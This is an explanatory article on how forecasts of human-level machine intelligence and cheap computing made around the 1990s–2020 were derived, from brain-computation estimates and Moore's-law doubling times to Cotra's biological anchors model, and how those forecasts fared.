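# Forecasts of machine intelligence and computing abundance around 2020: how they were made and how they fared

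## What forecasters expected around 2020

In the 1990s several writers on technology began to attach dates to the old idea that machines would one day do the intellectual work of people, and that this would profoundly change economic and social life. Many of those dates fell around 2020 or in the decade after it. The forecasters came from different fields. Vernor Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Hans Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher, and Ray Kurzweil was an inventor whose companies had made reading machines and music synthesizers. Peter Schwartz, a professional futurist, wrote with Peter Leyden, an editor at the technology magazine *Wired*. William Halal, a management scholar at George Washington University, ran TechCast, a standing panel of experts who estimated when particular technologies would arrive.

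The forecasters' dates refer to different things. Some concern computers, some concern what computers would be able to do, and some concern the world at large. Machine intelligence means computer systems that do intellectual work at or above human level. Computing abundance means computing so cheap and plentiful that it no longer limits what people do with it. A transformation is a change in the whole economy and society, as distinct from the invention that is supposed to cause it. One can arrive without the others. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought that without superhuman intelligence people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is roughly computing abundance without a transformation.

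### Vinge's argument of 1993

Vinge's essay, first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, listed four ways that greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Researchers might build a computer that was awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up". The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The first three depend on better hardware, and hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. Vinge concluded from that trend that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years.

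Vinge also argued that an intelligence better than the human one would be better at designing intelligences, so each generation would arrive sooner than the last. He took this idea from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had called an "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention people would ever need to make. Vinge compared the speedup with an earlier one in evolution. Natural selection has to try out each change in the world, while humans can run the experiment in their heads, thousands of times faster. He expected machines to speed up thinking by a similar factor. Vinge called the result the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. He also thought that nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a government that banned the work would leave it to someone else.

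In a parenthesis, Vinge reported the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. "Thirty years from now" is a safe forecast because the deadline moves along with whoever is speaking. Vinge responded by giving dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The dates meant that his claim could fail, but they did not address the poor record of earlier enthusiasts. Vinge's own essay contains an example from that record, Good's judgement that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. When Vinge spoke, Good's forecast had less than eight years left to run.

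The weak point in Vinge's forecast is the step from hardware to intelligence. He conceded that the software would probably be tricky, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. His forecast therefore depends heavily on the date of hardware parity, when a computer of a given price performs as many operations per second as the brain is estimated to. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years off, or between 2002 and 2032. That span is almost the same as Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence. If parity came late in it, no time would remain for the false starts, so his range is plausible only if the hardware comes early or the software follows it quickly.

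The workshop's participants also disagreed widely. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which might make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion.

Vinge's essay is easier to test than its tone suggests, because he described the signs of both failure and success. If the pessimists about neurons were right, or if the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle were right to argue against thinking machines, he expected hardware progress to begin leveling off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not improve chips further without automating design work. People would own some very powerful hardware, but no machine would ever wake up. If the Singularity was coming, he expected automation to take over higher and higher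 levels of work, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster.

### Moore's law and doubling times

Most of these dates rest on the steady growth known as Moore's law, a name that has covered several different claims. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors that could fit in a given area of chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Both statements are about density, not speed or price. Bostrom (1998) pointed out the ambiguity in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* and proposed reserving the name for exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, or price-performance. Anyone forecasting machine intelligence needs this version, but Moore's transistor counts are only indirect evidence for it. Density and speed had risen together until then, but in a postscript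 of 2000 Bostrom warned that density, speed and price-performance might diverge.

He also wrote that the law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, which from 1997 means 2012. Some of his own hardware forecasts are for later dates.

A doubling time is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. Over *t* years, a quantity with doubling time *T* grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*). Suppose $1,000 buys a computer that performs one billion operations a second. With a doubling time of two years, the same money buys two billion after two years, four billion after four, 32 billion after ten and about a trillion after twenty. With a doubling time of one year, it buys about a trillion after ten. So a forecaster in 1998 who needed a thousandfold improvement would have named 2008 with a one-year doubling time and 2018 with a two-year one. *When will computer hardware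 match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reported that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s, and that by the late 1990s the doubling time seemed to be 12 months.

The same arithmetic converts the disagreement at the 1992 workshop into years. At one doubling every 18 months, a thousandfold gap closes in 15 years and a ten-billionfold gap in 50, so the largest machines would reach parity in 2007 or in 2042. A ten-millionfold disagreement about neurons thus becomes a 35-year difference in dates. This partly explains why people with very different views of the brain could name dates within a few decades of one another, though the conversion holds only while the doubling continues.

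Economies grow much more slowly than computers improve. Schwartz and Leyden's article, whose opening is reproduced in the blog post *Wired Magazine 1997*, raised the prospect of a world economy that doubled every dozen years, or grew by about 6 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary for an economy, but a computer with a two-year doubling time improves 64-fold over the same period.

### What each date refers to

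Moravec's forecast for the 2020s was based on price. He expected supercomputers to have more than enough power to match a human mind within about a decade, but saw no reason for anyone to tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what an ordinary person can do. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected to happen in the 2020s. He expected the robots themselves before the middle of the century. His short paper thus contains three dates, one near 2008, one in the 2020s and one before 2050, and a careless reader could quote any of them as the year computers match the brain.

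Moravec (2004) described how his dates had changed in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In 1974 he reckoned that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble the necessary computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he was thinking of a supercomputer in about twenty years, if people worked as hard at it as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s he expected a sufficient machine for $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030, and in the late 1990s one for $1,000 by about 2030. Platt's complaint fits the early dates better than the later ones, because the early dates depended on crash programmes that nobody funded. After the mid-1980s Moravec wanted ten times the computing power for a tenth of the price, but costs had started to fall faster, so the date hardly moved.

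Bostrom gave a range of 2004 to 2024 for hardware, which was wide because both the brain and the doubling time were uncertain. The range applied to the world's best supercomputers, and he allowed up to another decade before AI researchers had such machines. His more famous date, within the first third of the century, was for superintelligence, which is much more demanding than human-level machine intelligence because it means an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills.

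Kurzweil separated the stages most explicitly. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected a $4,000 computer to match the brain's raw capacity in 2019. He restated the schedule in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), expecting a $1,000 computer to have the processing power of a brain by around 2020 and the software of intelligence to be largely mastered by 2029. The publisher's note in Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* traces the 2029 date to the 1999 book and its 2005 successor. He told Zacks (2000), in *The Story of the 21st Century*, that computing power was a "necessary but not sufficient condition", and he looked to the study of the human brain for the rest. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he dated the profound change in human capability to the 2040s in the 2005 book and expressly ruled out the early 2030s.

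Confusing these stages makes forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. The Foresight Institute's undated post *Early retirement* treats Moravec's 2040 and Kurzweil's 2020 as competing dates. But Moravec's 2040 was for a freely moving machine with human intellect, while Kurzweil's 2020 was for a computer with enough operations per second but not yet adequate software. It is fairer to compare Moravec's 2040 with Kurzweil's 2029, though Moravec's forecast was still more demanding because his machine had to find its way around a room.

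Dunn (2022) recalls in *The end of the Long Boom* that *Wired*'s July 1997 cover announced 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment, driven by new technology and open markets. Schwartz and Leyden did not predict when any machine would arrive.

| Forecaster | Written | Hardware | Machine intelligence | Economy and society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | No separate date | Superhuman intelligence, 2005–2030 | Upheaval almost at once after that |
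| Schwartz and Leyden | 1997 | None | None | A 25-year boom, to about 2020 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Brain-equivalent machine for about $1,000, 2020s | Humanlike robots before 2050 | No separate date |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Brain-equivalent supercomputer, 2004–2024 | A case for superintelligence by about 2033 | No separate date |
| Kurzweil | 1999, with later restatements | Brain-equivalent personal computer, 2019–2020 | Human level by 2029 | Profound transformation in the 2040s (2005 book) |
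| Halal's TechCast panel | 2000s to 2016 | Separate dates for separate technologies | About 2020 or the decade after | About 2020 or the decade after |

The forecasts in the table agree less about 2020 than their reputation suggests. Most of the predictions for that year concerned hardware, and *Wired*'s concerned an economic boom that did not depend on thinking machines. Vinge, Bostrom and the TechCast panel allowed for machine intelligence as early as 2020, but Vinge's range spans 25 years, and Bostrom's case covers the first third of the century.

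### Forecasts, scenarios and how to judge them

A forecast is a claim that something will happen by a stated date or with a stated probability. A scenario is a story of one possible future, which its authors may or may not present as likely. Events can refute a forecast, but a scenario that never happens may still have been worth thinking through, and planners normally want several that differ widely.

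Authors sometimes blur the line between scenarios and forecasts. A MetaFilter thread, *If you don’t make predictions, you’ll never know what to be surprised* (2023), preserves the sidebar in which *Wired* called the long boom "a scenario, one possible future" and listed ten things that might spoil it. The magazine's cover had no such caveat. A critique on The Good Men Project argues that futurists are not supposed to rely on a single story, and that Schwartz and Leyden turned theirs into a forecast by doing so. The objection is fair, since readers who were told "we're facing 25 years of prosperity" had good reason to take it as a prediction.

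By contrast, people read Bostrom's paper as firmer than he intended. He had promised to outline "the case for" superintelligence arriving in the first third of the century. In a 2008 postscript he explained that he had chosen the wording deliberately, that one could also outline a case against, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent, so its absence by then would not refute him.

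Conditional claims also need separate treatment. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala sorted predictions about AI into types. One of their examples was the claim that human-level AI will cause mass unemployment if it is easy to copy and cheap to run. Nobody can show that this is wrong until such AI exists. The claim about Moravec's Apollo-scale computer of 1974 is also conditional.

Vinge had derived the Singularity from a trend, but he later turned to scenarios. In a talk to computing professionals, Vinge (2005) advised against accepting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. He offered four scenarios instead. Three depended on whether hardware growth collapsed, levelled off, or continued long enough to produce successors to humanity. The fourth described pervasive law enforcement by computer. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely future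 that did not end in disaster, but he now treated it as one scenario among several, each with symptoms to watch for.

A forecast can be wrong about the date and right about the event. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not appear in the twentieth century, but that does not show whether such a machine is possible or whether it would set off the feedback he described. Treating an error about the date as an error about the event makes an early forecaster look like a crank. But a forecast is no use for planning if every missed date is excused.

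Each forecast is tested in three ways. The first test is whether the date was right, given any range or probability the forecaster attached to it. The second is whether the event happened as the forecaster defined it. Each event is judged in its own column of the table, so a correct forecast about hardware does not count as support for a claim about society. The third is whether the forecaster's reasoning held, because a correct date reached by a faulty argument gives little reason to trust the next date from the same source.

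Kurzweil told Zacks that he had predicted in the 1980s that a computer would take the world chess championship in 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The forecast was nearly right about the date and right in substance about the event, although Deep Blue won a match, not the title. Kurzweil based it on growth in computing power, and that reasoning was mostly right. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, but it used chips made specially for chess, and Moravec rated its general-purpose power at less than a thousandth of its power at the game.

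## The argument from the brain's computing power

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil reached their hardware dates by the same kind of argument. It has three premises:

1. The human brain does the equivalent of *R* operations per second.
2. An affordable computer will do *R* operations per second by a certain year.
3. Software that makes such a computer intelligent will follow soon after.

If all three premises hold, machine intelligence arrives shortly after the year in question. Forecasters could put numbers on the premises about the brain and the price of computers, and other people could check those numbers. The premise about software had no number, and it has caused most of the dispute.

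### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he had long worked on programs that do a similar job for robots. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one signals edges or movement in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. A computer that matched the retina would therefore execute a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS:

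10^6 fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions × 10^5 = 10^14 operations per second

This figure allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. Moravec accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he was assuming very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

The multiplication by 100,000 is the doubtful step. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate tenfold.

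The journal that published the 1998 paper also printed objections from readers, beginning with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*). Anders Sandberg pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. This was backwards, because a smaller multiplier would lower the estimate. His better objection was that the retina is flat, uniform and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more in the same volume. Counting signals between groups of cortical cells, Sandberg got about 10^16. Moravec agreed that the retina was atypical, but said he knew of no other part of the brain with a convincing equivalent in software. He thought his estimate could be too high or too low.

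Moravec also checked his figure against chess. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that the best player in the world could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he took this as support for the figure. The check is weak because nobody had measured what share of a grandmaster's brain works on chess, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible. The result also depends on how well people wrote chess programs in the 1990s, because a better program would need fewer instructions.

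### Bostrom's upper bound and later estimates

Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 as his lower figure and calculated an upper one by counting signals. He assumed 10^11 neurons with about 5,000 synapses each (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), and about 100 signals a second per synapse, each containing about 5 bits. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he wrote as 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

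Other people have arrived at very different numbers. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, took 10^16 from Kurzweil's 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 from a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom. It also lists an estimate from the engineer Eric Drexler, who in 2018 put the brain's basic capacity below 10^15. The most thorough study is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). After consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to do what the brain does.

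Sandberg and Bostrom's figures are so high because they estimated the computing power needed to copy the brain's machinery, either as a network of firing neurons, or with each cell's electrical behaviour included, or with its chemistry as well. A forecast of machine intelligence needs only the computing power required to match what the brain achieves, unless copying the brain turns out to be the only way to do that. Carlsmith estimated this second quantity 22 years after Moravec, with far more evidence, and came within a factor of ten of Moravec's answer, so the premise about the brain has held up fairly well.

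### From operations to dates

The rule for steady growth turns *R* into a date:

years to wait = doubling time × log2(*R* / present power)

The logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings still needed, so an eightfold gap takes three.

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Reaching 10^14 required a 67-fold improvement, or 6.1 doublings. That gives early 2004 with a doubling time of 12 months and early 2007 with 18 months, while the paper gives 2004 and 2008. Reaching 10^17 takes 16 doublings, which end in about 2014 or 2022, but the paper gives 2015 and 2024. The same calculation produces those later dates for the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17, so Bostrom probably rounded the number in his text but not in his calculation.

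The table applies the same starting point to the other estimates, with dates to the nearest year.

| Operations per second | Whose estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988 | 2001 | 2002 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, 2020 | 2007 | 2012 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2011 | 2017 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom, 1998, upper bound | 2014 | 2022 |
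| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, firing neurons | 2017 | 2027 |
| 10^22 | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, electrical detail | 2031 | 2047 |
| 10^25 | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, chemical detail | 2041 | 2062 |

These dates are for the best supercomputer in the world. Moravec cared about the machines that researchers used, and estimated that a typical AI program had about 500 MIPS in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. That level would be reached in about 2016 if computing power doubled every 12 months, 2024 if every 18 months and 2033 if every 24 months. Moravec's forecast of the 2020s implies a doubling time of between 15 and 21 months. He had reported that computers were doubling in power every 12 months, so his forecast was more cautious than a projection from that rate.

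A tenfold error in *R* adds or removes 3.3 doublings, which take 3.3 years at the faster pace and 5 years at the slower one. Forecasters could therefore be badly wrong about the brain and still name nearly the right year. An error in the doubling time shifts the date much more. If the doubling time is 24 months instead of 12, the wait doubles, and Moravec's date moves by nearly 18 years. *R* would have to be wrong by a factor of 200,000 to move the date that far at the faster pace.

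### What counts as affordable

Price enters the formula in the same way as *R*. When he wrote *Mind Children*, Moravec thought 10 trillion operations a second were necessary. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Between those dates the price falls by a factor of 10,000, so it halves 13.3 times in 20 years, or once every 18 months. Only a government or a large company could buy the hardware in the 2010 prediction. According to Moravec, several supercomputers had already passed 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s, earlier than he had predicted.

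Grace thought the $1,000 threshold far too strict. A machine that lasts three years and replaces a worker who earns $50 an hour is worth about $1 million, so firms should want one long before its price falls to $1,000. A threshold a thousand times higher brings the date forward by a little over a decade. Grace also calculated that in 2015, computing equivalent to a brain cost about $3 an hour on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and about $1,000 an hour on Kurzweil's. If Moravec was right about the brain, and if hardware mattered much more than software, Grace wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". No such revolution had begun by 2015, so either the brain does far more than 10^14 operations a second or software does not quickly follow hardware.

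By 1999 Moravec had allowed more time. In *Rise of the Robots*, published that year, he put a typical personal computer a millionfold short of the brain and expected the gap to close in 30 or 40 years, between 2029 and 2039. Scientific American's revised *Rise of the Robots* (2008), which went online in 2009, gives a gap of 10,000-fold and a wait of 20 or 30 years, so the end date hardly changed. Grace dated the extended forecast to 2009 and linked it to Moravec's remark that cost reductions had slowed, but the 1999 text already contains both. According to the two articles, the gap shrank a hundredfold in nine years, halving about every 16 months. At that rate the rest would have closed around 2026.

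### Whether AI stalled for want of computing power

AI had achieved little in forty years, which was the obvious objection to the software premise. Moravec answered that for most of that time the computing power available to researchers had not grown. He wrote in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) that AI laboratories used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Spending per machine fell as fast as the price of computing, so from 1960 to 1990 a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brain of an insect. After 1990 the machines could hardly get any cheaper and began to get faster, and programs started to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

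Moravec had held this view since the 1970s. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1978) compared AI with early aviation. Designing an aircraft with a weak engine is very hard, he argued, but with enough power almost anything will fly, and engineers can refine the design once it is flying. He calculated that the standard AI computer of the day was about a million times too slow to match human vision. His thesis adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

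Hanson asked which computer's power was supposed to determine the rate of progress in AI. If it was the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the best machine that any AI researcher had, Moravec needed to show that its power had also stayed flat. Moravec replied that AI researchers could never afford a real supercomputer. A few laboratories had the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, but he had never got more than about 40 MIPS out of one, when his desktop workstation ran at 20.

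Moravec also put his intuition into a small model. A thousand researchers each have a 100 MIPS computer that costs as much as they do, and the price of computing halves every year. Their computers reach the necessary 100 million MIPS in year 20. If half the researchers are fired and the savings are spent on computers, this happens in year 19. If only ten are kept, it happens in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the discoveries in time, because research needs much trial and error and some luck. This is reasonable, but it undermines the simple argument, because progress then depends on the number of trials as well as on the hardware. As Hanson replied, the model did not include how many trials AI would need or what each would cost.

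Hanson also objected to Moravec's evidence. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting programs had improved as computers got faster, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on speed. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and Moravec had no trend for those. Włodzisław Duch, who worked on neural networks in Poland, added that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second and "not much came out of it". Moravec thought that the earlier researchers had copied only the conscious surface of thought, and that the unconscious part needed trillions of operations per second as well as a vast store of knowledge. He also argued that evolution had produced human intelligence by blind trial and error in small steps, so engineers who could look at the result should be able to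 produce it too.

In the same exchange, Moravec said he was happy to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" and did not want to campaign for a crash programme. The remark is informal, but it is about AI itself, not only hardware, and it is bolder than his paper's mid-century date for robots.

Moravec's ladder of animals allows an early test of the software premise. Both versions of *Rise of the Robots* predict that by 2010 robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, would be able to do almost any simple chore. The 2008 version puts the necessary power at 20,000 MIPS and reports that a few high-end desktop computers already had 50,000. The hardware was therefore available on time, but nobody was selling such a robot in 2010. Moravec had said it would count against his argument if animal or human skills remained out of reach even when computers were powerful enough for a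 whole brain. The robot's absence in 2010 is weaker evidence than that, but it shows that software could lag well behind hardware even at the bottom of the ladder.

### Bostrom's route through neuroscience

Bostrom was more definite about where the software would come from. He proposed to learn how the brain learns, build an artificial network on the same principles, and educate it like a child. This could work soon only if the brain does not depend on a huge amount of inherited wiring, and he had evidence that it does not. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same from region to region and from species to species. Bostrom concluded that it may use only a few learning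 rules, and he offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists might know enough about them by 2012.

Bostrom's later postscripts update his forecast for both hardware and software. In 2000 he found hardware slightly ahead of schedule and noted that IBM planned a machine called Blue Gene that would exceed 10^15 operations a second in about 2005. By October 2005 the fastest supercomputer, Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10^14. That was about a quarter of the planned speed, but it exceeded Moravec's estimate for the brain and was reached within Bostrom's window of 2004 to 2008. The increase from the 1997 record is equivalent to a doubling every 12 to 13 months. On software, he reported no dramatic breakthrough in 2005 and no major one in 2008.

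Blue Gene's shortfall also affects another of Bostrom's dates. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom 2000), he assumed a doubling time of two years, which he called conservative, and expected supercomputers to reach his upper bound before 2019. That date follows if the calculation starts from 10^15 in 2005, but with Blue Gene/L's actual performance as the starting point, the same doubling time gives about 2022.

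The neuroscience has taken longer than Bostrom guessed. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, a working emulation of a human brain is probably still a few decades away. Bostrom's forecast required only the brain's basic principles, not a full copy, so this does not quite refute him. AI also succeeded by a method he had set aside, which counts more against his account. He wrote in 1998 that backpropagation, which trains a network by tracing its errors back through the connections and adjusting each one, worked for networks of a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". Engineers have since used it to train networks with many billions of connections. Bostrom was right that learning would beat hand-written rules and would need much more powerful computers, but he expected the learning rule to come from the brain.

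### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, revised the argument to estimate the total computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec and Bostrom had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10^23 operations to train.

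She derived it from several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. For most of them, she took a network about as powerful as the brain and multiplied its computing power by the estimated number of examples it would have to learn from. That number depends on whether the network must learn tasks that take seconds or tasks that take years. The largest anchor is all the computation done by all animal brains during evolution. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and, according to the research group Epoch AI, reserved 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. *Biological Anchors*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the results as a 10 per cent chance of transformative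 AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

The best-known attack on the argument came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had himself named 2020 as the most realistic date when he was a teenager in 1999. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He says the date of machine intelligence depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge, and that forecasters have a graph only for the first. In his view, the brain shows how much computing power evolution needed, and engineers will use computation so differently that the comparison is useless. He likens the forecasters' method to noticing that the brain runs on 20 watts and predicting machine intelligence for the year when computers can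 draw 20 watts.

Cotra did allow for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would halve the necessary computation every two or three years. Yudkowsky thought that over thirty years researchers would find a different approach, not just a more efficient version of the current one, so he expected the model's date to be too late. He also noted that its median estimate was about thirty years away, the same interval as in Platt's joke about AI forecasts.

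The comparison with 20 watts is less damaging than it looks, because extra computation had improved AI at one task after another, while nobody had found that extra electricity did so except by powering more computation. Yudkowsky is also unfair to Moravec in treating 2010 as his date for human-level AI. The passage in *Mind Children* gives 2010 as the date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer, and elsewhere the book puts human equivalence about 40 years off, near 2028. But Yudkowsky's main point still holds against the original argument, because computers passed Moravec's figure for the brain in 2005 and for years afterwards nobody knew what to run on them.

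Astral Codex Ten's 2026 reassessment, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra was right about most things but that her forecast was about twenty years too late. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but she underestimated progress in algorithms. She started from a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, and assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30 per cent a year. Measured progress at the frontier was about 200 per cent a year. Effective computing, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold. If growth were constant, the faster rate would close a gap of twelve powers of ten in about 12 years instead of 22. In 2025 John Crox put the measured rates into Tom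 Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, and its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that the forecast was too late, but for a reason he had not expected. By the time of the reassessment, no new approach had replaced training large neural networks, and most of the improvement since 2020 had come from more computation. This is also better evidence for Moravec's side of the 1998 exchange than any he had at the time. Language models acquired much of their common knowledge by training on text, so computing power partly solved even the problems that had seemed to depend on knowledge.

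According to Astral Codex Ten, leaving out every anchor except the human brain barely changes the result. As in Moravec's calculation, the date was much less sensitive to errors about the brain than to errors about the rate of growth. Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least, and the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had singled this out as a weakness. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model used fixed values for such rates instead of ranges. With the fixed values, it gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those that forecasters, by 2026, considered most likely.

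## Dates read off growth curves

Forecasters can also get a date by plotting computing power, world population, economic output or the major events of history against time and extending the curve. The date depends heavily on which kind of curve they choose, and past data often fit several kinds about equally well.

### Three kinds of curve

A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time, so no date on its curve is special. To get a date from the curve, a forecaster has to choose a threshold, as Moravec and Bostrom did with their estimates of the brain's computing power.

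If a quantity grows faster than exponentially, its doubling time shrinks. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but the quantity stays finite in every year. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit in before a certain year. That year is called a finite-time singularity, and the formula gives an infinite value there. A hyperbola therefore gives a date without the forecaster having to choose a threshold.

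An S-shaped curve starts like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. Suppose an exponential and a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, both start at 1, and the logistic has a ceiling of 1,000. When the exponential has doubled five times, it is at 32 and the logistic is at 31. After ten doublings the exponential is at 1,024 and the logistic at about 506. After twenty, the exponential has passed a million and the logistic is at 999. Nobody could have told the two apart at the fifth doubling from ordinary noisy data, but extending the exponential would give a date for reaching 10,000, a level the logistic never reaches.

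### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology improves faster than exponentially because it provides the tools for its own improvement. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, and people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper. In his small model, computing power per dollar is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the amount of computing people do. These assumptions give exponential growth, or double exponential growth if spending on computing also grows exponentially.

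For evidence, Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. From 1910 to 1950, speed per dollar took three years to double. The doubling time then fell to two years for the period up to 1966, and by 2001 it was down to one year. He matched these data with the formula

operations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's formula gives 2.5 billion operations a second for the year 2000. Its doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 8 months in 2050. Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 operations a second, and the formula reaches that level late in 2023. It reaches the computing power of ten billion brains, roughly the whole human race, in 2049. If the doubling time had stayed at 14 months after 2000, the two dates would have been about 2027 and 2067. So the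 acceleration hardly affects the date for one brain, but it brings the date for ten billion brains forward by about 18 years.

The choice of what to count affects the earlier date more. From 2000 onwards Kurzweil counted the simple calculations that imitate connections between neurons, which he thought would cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary ones. He estimated that this change brought the date forward by about six years. His printed formula gives 2023 without the lower cost and 2017 with it, but elsewhere in the essay he expected personal computers to match the brain by around 2020.

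Kurzweil applied the same law to technology in general. He thought the rate of progress doubled every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He got this figure by crediting each decade with the rate reached at its end. Smooth growth at the same pace gives a little under 15,000 years. A more serious problem is that nobody has a unit for progress in general, so people can't measure and check "years of progress" as they can operations per second per dollar.

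### Objections to the law

Kurzweil chose famous machines, and a few unrepresentative ones at the beginning of a series can change the shape of the whole curve. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues were less selective in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They used the best performance achieved up to each date in storing, transmitting and processing information, both in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of their six series began in the nineteenth century. The data ruled out a constant doubling time in all six, so Kurzweil was right that growth in computing had sped up over the long run.

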